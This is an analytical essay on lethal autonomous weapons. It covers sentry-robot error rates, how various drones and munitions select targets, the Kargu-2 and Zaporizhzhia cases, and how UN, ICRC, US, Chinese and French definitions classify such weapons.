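Suppose a soldier crawling through fog scores 0.6 and a farmer bending over a sack scores 0.5. The robot flags neither at a threshold of 0.7 and both at 0.4. Lowering the threshold catches more intruders, but if the robot fires without approval, it also shoots more innocent people. StrategyPage says sensors missed North Korean troops in 2007, and an army with that experience would be tempted to lower the threshold. Only a better sensor or better software can reduce missed intruders and false alarms at the same time.

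The invented numbers below illustrate the effect. They describe a detector much better than any real sentry's, because it can tell hostile people from harmless ones to some extent. At its middle setting, it flags 95% of hostile people and 2% of harmless people. Of every 1,000 people who enter the area, 10 are hostile. Fractions of a person are averages over many groups of 1,000.

| Threshold | Hostile people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of those flagged who are hostile |
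|---|---|---|---|
| High (flags 80% of hostile, 0.1% of harmless) | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Middle (flags 95% of hostile, 2% of harmless) | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Low (flags 99% of hostile, 10% of harmless) | 9.9 | 99 | 9% |

At the middle setting, about two thirds of the people flagged are harmless, even though the detector is wrong about only 2% of harmless people. There are so many more harmless people that 2% of them outnumber nearly all of the hostile ones. Statisticians call the proportion of hostile people in the whole group the base rate. If p is the base rate, s the share of hostile people the detector flags and f the share of harmless people it flags, then

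share of those flagged who are hostile = sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

The best threshold also depends on what happens after the alarm. Moving from the high setting to the middle one catches an average of 1.5 more hostile people and flags about 19 more harmless ones. If each alarm goes to a guard, the guard has 19 more pictures to check, which is reasonable as long as the guard really looks. If each alarm fires the gun, up to 19 more harmless people could die. So if an army tuned a robot to alert guards and later switched it to automatic fire without changing the threshold, the robot would be firing at a setting nobody had chosen for that use.

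### What an empty zone contributes

If the same invented detector, at its middle setting, is used where 900 of every 1,000 people who enter are hostile, it flags 855 hostile people and 2 harmless ones, so more than 99% of those it flags are hostile. The detector is no better than before, but it flags fewer harmless people because fewer of them enter.

Real sentries depend on their location even more than this. SIPRI notes that they recognise targets mainly by heat and movement, so they cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. A detector that only recognises humans is about as likely to flag a harmless person as a hostile one. When s equals f in the formula, they cancel out and the answer is p. However good the robot's cameras are, if 1% of the people in the zone are hostile, 1% of the people it flags will be hostile.

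Lin and colleagues explain that the SGR-A1 doesn't need to tell friend from foe, because the army presumes that anyone who enters the DMZ is an enemy. Velez-Green writes that Samsung's engineers programmed the robot to treat any human there as an enemy. The people who close off the zone therefore make the judgement that a person inside it is hostile, and that judgement is only as reliable as the fence, warning signs and patrols that keep out people who aren't enemies.

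Velez-Green thinks automatic fire is acceptable in the DMZ because the zone is so heavily fortified that no civilians are in it, and most North Korean refugees go through China instead. He accepts that the same robot would do more harm than good on the US-Mexico border, where the great majority of people who cross illegally are no military threat. SIPRI reports that writers disagree about the law. Some hold that unsupervised fire could be lawful where nobody would reasonably expect civilians, while others hold that a robot unable to recognise civilians is unlawful anywhere.

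Velez-Green overstates how empty the DMZ is. The South Korean farming village of Daeseong-dong lies inside it. Most refugees go through China, but not all do, and StrategyPage's account of the 2007 trial includes refugees among the people the sensors failed to detect. Its 2026 article also mentions a South Korean criminal who tried to escape arrest by crossing the DMZ.

An area can be almost empty without the few people in it being hostile. Suppose two infiltrators, two defectors and a fugitive enter a stretch of the zone in a quiet year. The fence has kept out thousands of harmless people, but three of the five who got in still pose no military threat. In an invasion, thousands of soldiers would cross the same ground, and nearly everyone the robot detected would be hostile. Presuming that any intruder is an enemy is therefore much safer in war than during the decades of armistice, which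 would make up most of the robot's time on watch.

Velez-Green's strongest case for automatic fire is a mass attack in which waves of intruders overwhelm operators who each control several robots. But The Register expected a full invasion to destroy fixed machine guns quickly, since an ordinary infantry company has weapons that can knock them out, and thought the robots would mainly serve as a tripwire. If so, the SGR-A1 probably wouldn't last long in the kind of battle where it would be least likely to shoot an innocent person.

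For the remaining mistakes, Velez-Green relies on switching the robot off, either with a signal from the operator or a switch on the machine. He admits that this might not save the first people it wrongly fires at.

### Surrender, injury and defection

An intruder may be an enemy soldier whom the law still protects, for example because he is surrendering. Human Rights Watch published a photograph of the SGR-1 being tested with a soldier playing a surrendering enemy. The test shows that the robot's makers had thought about surrender, but not how often the software would recognise a surrendering soldier at night, in rain, or behind a bush.

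Raised hands are also only one way to surrender, and a man with a broken arm may not be able to raise it. A wounded soldier looks much like a sniper lying in wait if he lies still, and moves like someone trying to get past the guards if he crawls towards help.

Defectors are an even harder case. A North Korean soldier who wants to defect has to hide from his own army, so he will probably come at night, stay low and avoid the roads, and he may be carrying his rifle. An infiltrator would do the same. The defector may want a South Korean guard to find him, but a camera cannot detect his intent.

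A lost farmer has no code to give. If he shouted back that he was lost, a guard would understand, but a system built to check codes could not use the explanation. He also may not hear the challenge over the wind or have time to respond.

Better recognition would resolve some of these cases but make others worse. SIPRI reports that DODAAM was working on software to tell friend from foe by uniform. But a defecting soldier wears the enemy's uniform and an infiltrator can dress as a farmer, so the software could identify their clothes correctly and still misjudge both men. The Super aEgis II can also reportedly sense explosives under a person's clothing. That would be better evidence of a threat than a thermal outline, but its value depends on how often the sensor is wrong.

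Software that recognises surrender needs a threshold too. If it accepts any raising of the arms, an attacker can fake surrender to get closer, but if it requires an exact pose, the robot may kill someone who was giving up.

Human sentries also make mistakes in all of these situations. Velez-Green points out that they get tired, frightened and angry, and a frightened soldier facing a figure in the dark may fire too soon. A robot has no life to protect, so its operators can wait, ask more questions or send a patrol, at the risk of losing a machine that reportedly cost about $200,000. The army keeps this advantage even if a person has to approve every shot, because it comes from putting a machine at the fence instead of a soldier. Automatic fire gives up some of the advantage, since its main benefit is speed.

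The published accounts contain no independent measurements of how often any of the three sentries misses a person, raises a false alarm or fails to recognise a surrender, so it is hard to judge how serious these problems are in practice. In its brochure, Samsung Techwin promises detection and tracking in any weather but gives no error rate. StrategyPage reported that in the 2007 field trial the sensors were neither sensitive nor reliable enough to replace the guards.

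## Weapons that fall between the two

Many weapons share some features with the GPS-programmed drone and some with the self-firing sentry robot, and several are decades old. We can compare them by what a person decides before the attack, what the sensors determine after that, and the area and length of time over which they do so.

### From a locked missile to a searching drone

To fire a heat-seeking anti-tank missile, a gunner finds a tank in the sight, locks the missile's seeker on to it and pulls the trigger. The missile follows the tank if it moves, so the gunner can take cover. The gunner has already chosen which tank to hit, and the seeker tracks its position over a few kilometres, usually for less than a minute. But if smoke hides the tank and the seeker picks up a burning car instead, the missile will hit the car, which nobody selected.

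Many small attack drones in Ukraine now have a similar lock. A pilot flies the drone by radio, watching the picture from its camera, and marks a vehicle on the screen. Software then finds the same vehicle in each new image and keeps the drone pointed at it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. This is a form of terminal guidance, or steering in the last part of the flight. At 100 km/h the last 500 metres take 18 seconds, and without a link the pilot can't call off the attack in that time, even if a child runs up to the vehicle. Still, the pilot chose the vehicle from a live picture seconds earlier, much closer to the strike than the decision behind a GPS-programmed drone.

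The Phalanx is an American gun that protects warships from missiles in the last seconds before they hit. In automatic mode, its radar measures the speed and course of approaching objects, and the gun fires at any that fit the profile of an incoming missile. A missile that appears over the horizon 20 km away and flies at 300 metres per second arrives in about 67 seconds. The gun can reach only about 1.5 km, so it has five seconds to destroy the missile. The crew decide when to switch automatic mode on and off, but they don't choose the gun's targets while it is on.

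In that respect the Phalanx works like a sentry robot that fires without approval. Its target profile makes it less worrying, because very few harmless things fly low and straight at a warship at 300 metres per second, while harmless people often walk across fields. The conditions of use matter too. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the laws of war, reprints a 2021 statement in which the ICRC said that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for limited periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. A warship at sea usually meets all of those conditions.

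A landmine meets almost none of them. A soldier chooses where to bury it, and anyone who steps on its pressure plate sets it off. It covers an area no bigger than a footstep, but it may stay active for decades after the war has ended. Its sensor does far less than the Phalanx's radar and computer, and cannot distinguish a soldier from a cow. The mine is dangerous to civilians because its sensor is so crude and nobody supervises it or switches it off.

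The Harpy, the Israeli drone whose design Iranian engineers copied, searches for its target. Crews launch it from the ground into an area where it can circle for up to nine hours, according to a Verge article by James Vincent, which Rešlová also reprints. It scans for the radar signals of air defences and dives onto any radar it finds. The long flight time is useful because air-defence crews often switch their radars off to avoid giving away their position. The people who launch a Harpy choose the area and the kind of signal, and the receiver determines which radar the drone hits and when.

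In the same article, Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher who writes on drone warfare, defends this kind of sensor by pointing out that a child walking down the street won't have a high-powered radar in a backpack. The signal is good evidence of what the Harpy is about to hit, but no evidence of who is nearby. A mobile radar that was in an empty field at launch may be next to a hospital eight hours later.

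A similar drone could use a camera instead of a radar receiver, with software that recognises a class of objects, such as trucks, fuel tanks or people. The people who launch it set the area, the class and perhaps a time limit, and anything that looks like a member of the class can trigger an attack. Kallenborn worries that the software might classify a child as a soldier, and he cites a study in which changing a single pixel changed what a machine-vision system recognised.

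A drone that flies at 100 km/h and scans a strip 500 metres wide searches 50 square kilometres in an hour, while the SGR-A1's gun, with its reported range of 800 metres, covers about one square kilometre in front of it. The presumption that intruders are hostile is plausible only because an army can fence off a square kilometre of border and put up warning signs. It usually can't do that with 50 square kilometres of enemy-held ground.

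| Weapon | What a person fixed | What the sensors determined | Area | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS-programmed drone | The coordinates | The drone's own position, nothing about the target | One point | Often hours from launch to impact |
| Missile locked on a target | The particular object | Where that object moved | A few kilometres | Usually under a minute |
| Drone that holds a marked target | The particular object, on a screen | Where that object moved after the link failed | The last stretch of the flight | Seconds |
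| Phalanx | The profile, and when to switch on automatic mode | Which incoming object to shoot, and when | About 1.5 km around the ship | As long as the crew leave it in automatic mode |
| Landmine | The spot | Who or what sets it off, and when | A footstep or a wheel's width | Years, sometimes decades |
| Harpy | The search area and the type of radar signal | Which radar to hit, and when | The search area | Up to nine hours |
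| Drone that searches for a class of object | The search area and the class | Which object to hit, and when | Possibly tens of square kilometres | Until it attacks or runs out of power |
| Sentry robot that fires without approval | The ground, the profile and the hours of operation | Which person to shoot, and when | The ground within range of the gun | Possibly months |

The weapons in this range differ most in what a person chose. A person chose a particular place or object for the GPS-programmed drone, the locked missile and the drone that holds a marked target, but only a description for all the others, whose sensors determined what fitted it. The table doesn't rank the weapons by danger, because a Phalanx that selects its own targets for an hour at sea puts fewer civilians at risk than a GPS-programmed drone with the wrong address.

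### How a fixed destination becomes a search

A GPS-programmed drone can easily become a weapon that selects its own target. Suppose planners enter the coordinates of a fuel tank, and the drone also carries a camera and software that recognises fuel tanks. If the software is allowed to correct the drone's course only within 10 metres of the coordinates, it will almost certainly find the tank the planners chose or none. If it is allowed to search within 500 metres, it could find several tanks and select which one to hit.

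The expected number of other tanks within a search radius r is

N = d × πr²,

where d is the number of tanks per unit of area, if they are scattered at random. With four tanks per square kilometre, N is about 0.001 for a radius of 10 metres and about 3 for a radius of 500 metres. In the wider search the planners have chosen a neighbourhood, and the software selects the tank. The camera, the computer and the recognition software are the same in both cases, and the only difference is one number in the settings. As Kallenborn puts it in the Verge article, autonomy is "at core, a matter of programming".

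A drone can also navigate by camera instead of satellite without using the camera to select a target. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Ukrainian intelligence found that Russia's V2U drone navigates by comparing live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, probably because Ukrainian jamming had made satellite navigation unreliable.

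Jamming also pushes armies towards autonomy in targeting, and how much autonomy they need depends on when the link fails. If it fails after the pilot has marked a target, tracking software can finish the attack. If it fails before the pilot has found a target, the drone can attack only a fixed point, which is useless against a truck that has driven away, or something that its own software selects. The further from the target an army expects jamming, the more reason it has to let software find targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) separates two uses of AI in the "last mile" of an attack. In some weapons, the software makes the final selection within narrow limits that people set. In others, it is a fail-safe for when interference cuts the operator off.

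A drone without a radio link also transmits nothing for defenders to pick up. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, examined one such drone and warned that a drone detector "no longer saves you", according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* (in Romanian).

An army can still have people choose targets when radio signals are jammed. Some drones in Ukraine trail a long optical fibre, which jamming can't affect, so their pilots keep a live picture until impact. But the fibre limits how far the drones can fly, and it can snag or break.

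### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya sent the Security Council a 548-page report on the country's civil war, with its *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). A short passage in the report led newspapers to suggest that killer robots had hunted people down for the first time.

The passage concerns an offensive, begun in late March 2020, in which forces of the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli broke out of the city and drove back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a commander from eastern Libya. The panel wrote that armed drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, along with other loitering munitions, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed "to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and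 the munition".

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a small four-rotor drone that carries an explosive charge and dives at its target. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, points out in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that, unlike the Harpy, the Kargu-2 is designed for use against people, so a wrong match is far more likely to kill someone who should have been spared.

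Because of the "or" in the panel's wording, it is unclear which weapons hit which convoys. A weapon that doesn't require a data link may still have had one that day. The panel reported "significant casualties" but did not attribute any death to a Kargu-2 attacking on its own, and it didn't explain how the drones had recognised their targets. Government forces were also firing 155 mm guns and rocket launchers in the same offensive, which Jack McDonald of King's College London argued made it even harder to attribute casualties to any one system.

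There is good evidence that the drone was in Libya. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reports that the remains of one were found there, and in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021), anonymous Turkish military sources confirmed that forces had used Kargu-2s several times. But the same sources said that the drones had flown autonomously only as far as the target area, where operators on the ground decided on each strike.

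Turkish officials and the manufacturer, STM, denied the claim. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that Turkey could technically field this capability but never attacked a target it had not identified with complete certainty. STM's chief executive said an operator has to press a button, according to The EurAsian Times. But the company had advertised machine-learning software that could respond to "stationary or mobile targets", including people, and a mode in which the drone attacks without a data link.

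STM had a commercial reason to boast about autonomy before the UN report and a political reason to play it down afterwards. Turkey also had reason to be cautious, because sending the drones to Libya "most certainly" broke the UN arms embargo, according to *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. So neither the advertising nor the denials are strong evidence of how anyone used the Kargu-2 in March 2020.

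Kallenborn thinks the panel's report "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to find targets. McDonald accepts that the Kargu-2 can be used autonomously but says that we don't necessarily know whether anyone used it that way. McDonald's reading fits the report better. UNIDIR adds that drones that only locked on to a target and tracked it would have been closer to heat-seeking missiles, and that a soldier on the ground could not have told the difference. Inspecting the drone's internals might not reveal the difference either.

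### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line. It hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

In an investigation published in August, The New York Times reported that operators had sent the drone to this particular station, and that software on board then appeared to select the object to hit, probably propane tanks. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the newspaper relied on the findings of Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this drone and of others that had struck the city. All were Molniyas, a type of small Russian attack drone.

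The investigators found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The wreckage contained Jetson Orins, small computers that the American chipmaker Nvidia sells for robotics and machine vision. The data on the module they examined was unencrypted, so the investigators could see stored pictures of the terrain and code that, they said, listed the kinds of objects the software had been trained to recognise and attack.

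The drone had no antenna, so nobody could have been steering it by radio, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that it could still have been following a programmed route. The terrain pictures suggest that it navigated by camera, and only the code suggests that it could select a target.

It isn't clear whether that code came from the drone that killed three people. Meduza reports that the unencrypted computer was in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) links it to the wreckage of other Russian drones. If the code came from another Molniya, it is evidence of what Molniyas can do, and the investigators inferred that the one that struck Zaporizhzhia worked the same way.

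The newspaper's reporters saw two Molniyas that had failed to explode in earlier attacks and photographed the computer inside each. Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that the hardware was its own. This independently confirms the computer, but not what its software did on 6 July. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three does not appear in the article, and according to Outlook India, Russia has not publicly confirmed using autonomous targeting.

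The crash alone doesn't settle the matter, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates would also hit a building in its way, and this one never reached the tanks it was supposedly aiming for. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Rzeczpospolita reports that she said this would hold only if the findings were confirmed, but The Insider's version doesn't include that condition.

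Autonomous selection is still the best explanation, because a drone that only needed to reach a point on a map would have no obvious reason to carry code for recognising and attacking propane tanks. But it depends on Ukrainian specialists having read that code correctly and on the software having run normally that day.

Even if the explanation is right, people, not the software, chose to attack a petrol station. Rzeczpospolita, citing local services, reports that the Russian drones were aimed at petrol stations, fuel dispensers and propane tanks as well as military sites. The software probably selected an object within a place the operators had already chosen, and neither selected the building where the drone exploded. A pilot with the final decision might have steered the drone around the wall, but would not have called off the attack on the station.

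### What Russia and Ukraine were using in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented use of machine vision on both sides is tracking targets that people have already chosen. Meduza reports that until the recent experiments, this was the only way either army had used it on a large scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition that uses an Nvidia computer to track targets.

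Most of the evidence about Russian drones that select their own targets comes from Ukraine. Ukraine's defence intelligence agency describes the V2U as a loitering munition with artificial intelligence. Beskrestnov believes that Russia uses the V2U to train its software and then put the same camera and computer combination into the Molniya. He has also described a modified Geran, the "Geran Seeker", with automatic target recognition. If he is right about the Geran Seeker, a drone that originally just flew to set coordinates now has a version that can find a target by its appearance.

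Ukrainian units say they first shot down AI-equipped Molniyas in late June 2026, according to *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time* (2026), a trade-press report from sUAS News. The units say the Russians typically launched up to ten at a time. Their account is useful evidence that the drones were flying without radio links, but an interceptor crew can't see how a drone selects its target.

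A powerful onboard computer does not prove that a weapon selects its own targets. In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence reported finding a Jetson Orin computer module in the S-71M Monokhrom, a new Russian cruise missile. Markings showed that the module dated from March 2025, after Western countries had restricted such exports to Russia. The find shows that such modules still reach Russia despite the restrictions, but the module could be there to navigate, track a target or select one.

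Ukraine's defence ministry said in June 2026 that new interceptor drones could carry out most of an attack on an incoming Shahed drone by themselves, after an operator had picked the target and given the order. Those interceptors belong in the same category as the locked missile. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were also testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets on their own. Meduza found no reports of deaths from those tests.

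A more serious claim is that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers without human oversight during a test near the eastern town of Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays the claim from a report published in June 2026 and treats it as unconfirmed. If it is true, the test came about two years before the strike in Zaporizhzhia, and the targets were people rather than fuel tanks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also quotes a Ukrainian commander as saying that his forces "already conduct fully robotic operations without human intervention". He might have meant that software selected the targets, or only that no soldiers went forward with the machines.

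Independent analysts can establish where a drone struck more easily than who selected the target. France 24's Observers team analysed 13 videos of strikes posted by Ukrainian units. Some of the strikes used the Hornet, a drone partly operated by AI. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that nine of the strikes took place more than 80 km behind the front. An analyst can locate a strike by matching the road in the video to a map, but footage of a drone approaching a truck looks the same whether a pilot or the software chose the target.

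## How official definitions separate the two

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They moved the talks to a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2017, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2025). The group calls its subject lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). It adopts its reports by consensus, so any party can block wording it dislikes.

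In September 2026 the group agreed on the description of LAWS in paragraph 25 of its final report. The report lists elements of a possible instrument but does not settle whether it would be legally binding. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the CCW's review conference in November agreed to two more years of work but not to negotiations on binding rules, so for now paragraph 25 does not bind any state. It is still the nearest thing to a common official answer on which weapons are autonomous. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts the description among the good points of a report it considers badly watered down.

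### What paragraph 25 covers

Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the adopted opening. It treats arms and other equipment "operating together" as a lethal autonomous weapon system if the whole is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

A few hours before delegations adopted the report, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how they understood the paragraph. His remarks are in an unofficial UN transcript produced by speech-recognition software. He said that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them, so the purpose a weapon was designed for and its main function make no difference. The group had considered proposals to use those tests but had not adopted them. A turret intended only to alert guards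 would therefore count if it could also find and shoot people by itself.

Subparagraph (a) deals with how much people must decide in advance before a weapon stops counting as a LAWS. As the chair explained it, giving the weapon a category or class of targets is not enough, because the weapon still determines which objects in that class to attack. It is enough if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined a specific target or a "specific group of targets"; his example was a particular formation they had identified. On this reading, a drone that an officer sends to attack any tank in a valley is a LAWS, but it would not be one if he had marked three tanks on a photograph as its targets.

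Subparagraph (b) keeps a weapon in the category even if an army can also use it without killing anyone, for example to destroy equipment. Subparagraph (c) leaves governments free to revise the description.

The chair spoke before a last evening meeting at which delegations still had to finish the report. The adopted opening contains the phrase "is capable of" as he quoted it. For the subparagraphs, his remarks are better evidence of what delegations meant than of the wording they adopted.

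### How the wording changed

The text was simpler nine months earlier. The working draft of 18 December, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), described a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator's intervention. A weapon still counted as a LAWS even if a person had set the parameters of its targets. The draft had no exception for a specific target or group, and it mentioned loss of life only to explain that a weapon need not cause any to qualify. In January, the chair presented his changes to observers, including campaign groups and states outside the treaty (Acheson, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, 2026).

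By the end of August 2026 the draft contained the exception, and several governments were worried about it. Ireland called it a loophole on the afternoon of 31 August, according to the UN's machine transcript of the meeting (UN, 2026), arguing that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. Brazil had proposed adding words about the time and circumstances of the attack, and Ireland, Panama, Nigeria and New Zealand supported the idea. Germany was still studying it, but noted that others feared the exclusion of systems like fire-and-forget weapons would make the category too narrow. New Zealand said it understood that the exception was important to other governments but did not name them, so the afternoon's debate does not clearly show who wanted it.

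Delegations also argued about where to put the word "specific". The chair suggested "specific group of targets", while the ICRC, Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets". Bangladesh explained that under the chair's wording a weapon might pick individual targets from a broad category, whereas under the alternative a person would have determined every target in the group. Spain thought the extra word added nothing, since a group of specific targets is already specific. South Korea was willing to consider Pakistan's suggestion to drop the group and mention only specific targets. The chair was still using his own word order on the last day, but his explanation on the record partly met Bangladesh's concern by ruling out classes from which the weapon itself selects targets.

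South Korea wanted the opening to mention lethal force, because the group's mandate concerns lethal weapons. Panama objected that the law of war protects civilians from injury as well as death, and protects civilian objects too. New Zealand warned that any mention of lethality would have to refer clearly to what the weapon could do, because a particular attack might only injure someone. The adopted opening mentions loss of life. The chair stated that "is capable of" also applies to the manner of engagement, which supplies the clarification New Zealand had asked for.

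The United States asked to replace "functionally integrated" with different wording and "a human" with "a human being". The first request led to "operating together", a change that Sari considers important. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a separate paper of 31 August containing only the chair's suggestions on paragraph 25. The chair was still working on the paragraph on 3 September and asked delegations to leave it alone because it might change again, according to that day's UN (2026) transcript.

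### The ICRC, American, Chinese and French definitions

ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021) describes weapons that, after a person activates them, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Something in the weapon's surroundings triggers the strike by matching a target profile, which the ICRC calls a "generalized approximation of a type of target". ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2022) adds that the weapon "self-initiates a strike" in response to what its sensors detect. Neither definition requires the weapon to be lethal or to use artificial intelligence. Both describe what happens in an attack, whereas paragraph 25 describes what a weapon can do.

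The American definition is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Sari's 2026 paper cites the version of 25 January 2023, which replaced one from 2012. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The GGE's exception for specific targets closely resembles this second category. A missile that finds its target after launch also counts as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use procedures that make its seeker likely to detect only the targets they chose. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for both categories.

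China's test is much harder to meet. In a 2018 position paper for the GGE, China listed five features of the weapons it had in mind: they carry enough explosive or other means to kill, no person intervenes at any point in the task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China used the same five features to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it distinguished from acceptable ones that stay under human control.

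Hardly any existing weapon has all five features, and few armies would want to buy one that they couldn't stop and that attacked regardless of the target. A ban using this definition would therefore affect almost no weapon now in service. China's list describes what states should prohibit, and a prohibition can reasonably cover less than a general description such as paragraph 25. But a government that agreed only to the prohibition could truthfully say that it opposed autonomous weapons while it bought sentry robots that fire on their own.

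France distinguishes fully autonomous lethal weapons from partially autonomous ones. In a 2021 opinion, its defence ministry's ethics committee described a fully autonomous weapon as one that could change its own operating rules, including its rules for attacking, beyond the limits its commanders had set and without their assessing the situation. With a partially autonomous weapon, commanders first assess the situation, then delegate tasks such as identifying and engaging targets, within limits of time and place. France would rule out fully autonomous weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones. Most of the weapons debated in Geneva are only partially autonomous by these definitions.

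Some countries reserve the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS) for machines with human-level cognition, while others see no need for a definition, according to Eurasia Review's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

### Five weapons under five definitions

The table applies each definition to five weapons. The drone sent to coordinates is a basic Geran with no camera. The sentry robot is a turret with both modes, like the Super aEgis II. The radar-hunting munition is the Harpy. The last case is the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, assuming the investigators were right that its software selected an object at the petrol station. No official body has classified these five weapons together, so the table's answers come from applying the wording of each definition.

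| Weapon | Paragraph 25: a LAWS? | ICRC: autonomous? | US directive | China: all five features? | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone sent to coordinates | No | No | Semi-autonomous | No | Neither kind |
| Sentry robot firing by itself | Yes | Yes | Autonomous | No | Partially autonomous |
| The same robot awaiting approval | Yes, because it can also fire by itself | No | Unclear | No | Partially autonomous at most |
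| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Yes | Yes | Autonomous | No | Partially autonomous |
| Drone that picks an object at a site | Yes, unless people chose the particular objects | Yes, unless people chose the particular objects | Autonomous, unless people chose the particular objects | No | Partially autonomous |

Every definition except China's puts the GPS-programmed drone and the self-firing robot in different categories. People chose the drone's target before launch, and none of the definitions limits how long before, so a five-hour flight doesn't make a drone more autonomous than a five-minute one.

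China's definition excludes all of these weapons, but for different reasons. The sentry robot follows a fixed profile, and an operator can switch it off. The Harpy comes closer to meeting the definition because no person intervenes between launch and strike, but it attacks only radar signals and doesn't learn in flight. Eurasia Review notes that its manufacturer calls it fully autonomous. But under France's proposed definitions it is only partially autonomous, because people set its search area and the type of signal it attacks, and it can't change either.

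### A robot that could fire alone but waits

The definitions differ most on the sentry robot that waits for approval to fire. Under the ICRC's definition, it isn't an autonomous weapon in that mode, because a guard decides on each shot. It is always a LAWS under paragraph 25, because the chair said that what matters is what a system can do.

The American wording supports either answer. The turret "can" select and engage targets by itself, which suggests that it is autonomous. But a soldier who activates it in approval mode intends it to engage only the targets he selects, which fits the directive's description of a semi-autonomous weapon. Without an automatic mode, the turret would clearly be semi-autonomous and would also fall outside paragraph 25.

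A test of what a turret can do is harder to evade than a test of how it is set. An army can promise to keep its turrets in approval mode and then change the setting in a minute, and a foreign inspector has no way of knowing which setting a soldier used. A capability test also places little burden on a careful army, because if guards really do decide on every shot, the army should have no trouble meeting a requirement for human control.

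The drawback is that the turret's classification under paragraph 25 is the same whether or not a guard approved a particular shot. The category identifies weapons that need rules, but if a turret kills a farmer, investigators will also need a record of how soldiers used it to find out whether a guard approved the shot.

Software can add or remove a capability, which also makes it unclear which weapons count as capable. A turret is presumably still capable of automatic operation if its manufacturer locks that mode with a password, but not if the manufacturer deletes the code. A small attack drone with a camera and a powerful computer may need only a new program to search for targets. Paragraph 25 would cover a large share of the drones now flying over Ukraine if "capable" included every weapon that an update could convert. If it included only what is installed today, an army could wait until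 war broke out to install the program. The second reading is more practical, because nobody could list all the weapons that some future program might convert, but governments would have to check weapons again after each significant update.

### What "identify" adds

The older phrase is "select and engage", and the GGE argued for years about whether to put "identify" in front of it. In November 2024 the group provisionally accepted wording, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that covered systems able to "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* reports that the chair's next version had only "select and engage", and that this became one of the most debated issues of the week. The December 2025 draft restored "identify" and dropped the "or", and the adopted text keeps that structure.

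If I, S and E stand for the machine's ability to identify, select and engage, the three versions are:

- November 2024: (I or S) and E
- September 2025: S and E
- December 2025 and September 2026: I and S and E

Read literally, each version covers fewer weapons than the one before it. A pilot might mark a tank on a screen and leave the drone's software to recognise the tank and steer into it. The 2024 wording could have covered that drone, because the software identifies and engages the target even though the pilot selected it, but the 2025 wording wouldn't. The adopted wording would also leave out a weapon that selects from objects people have already identified.

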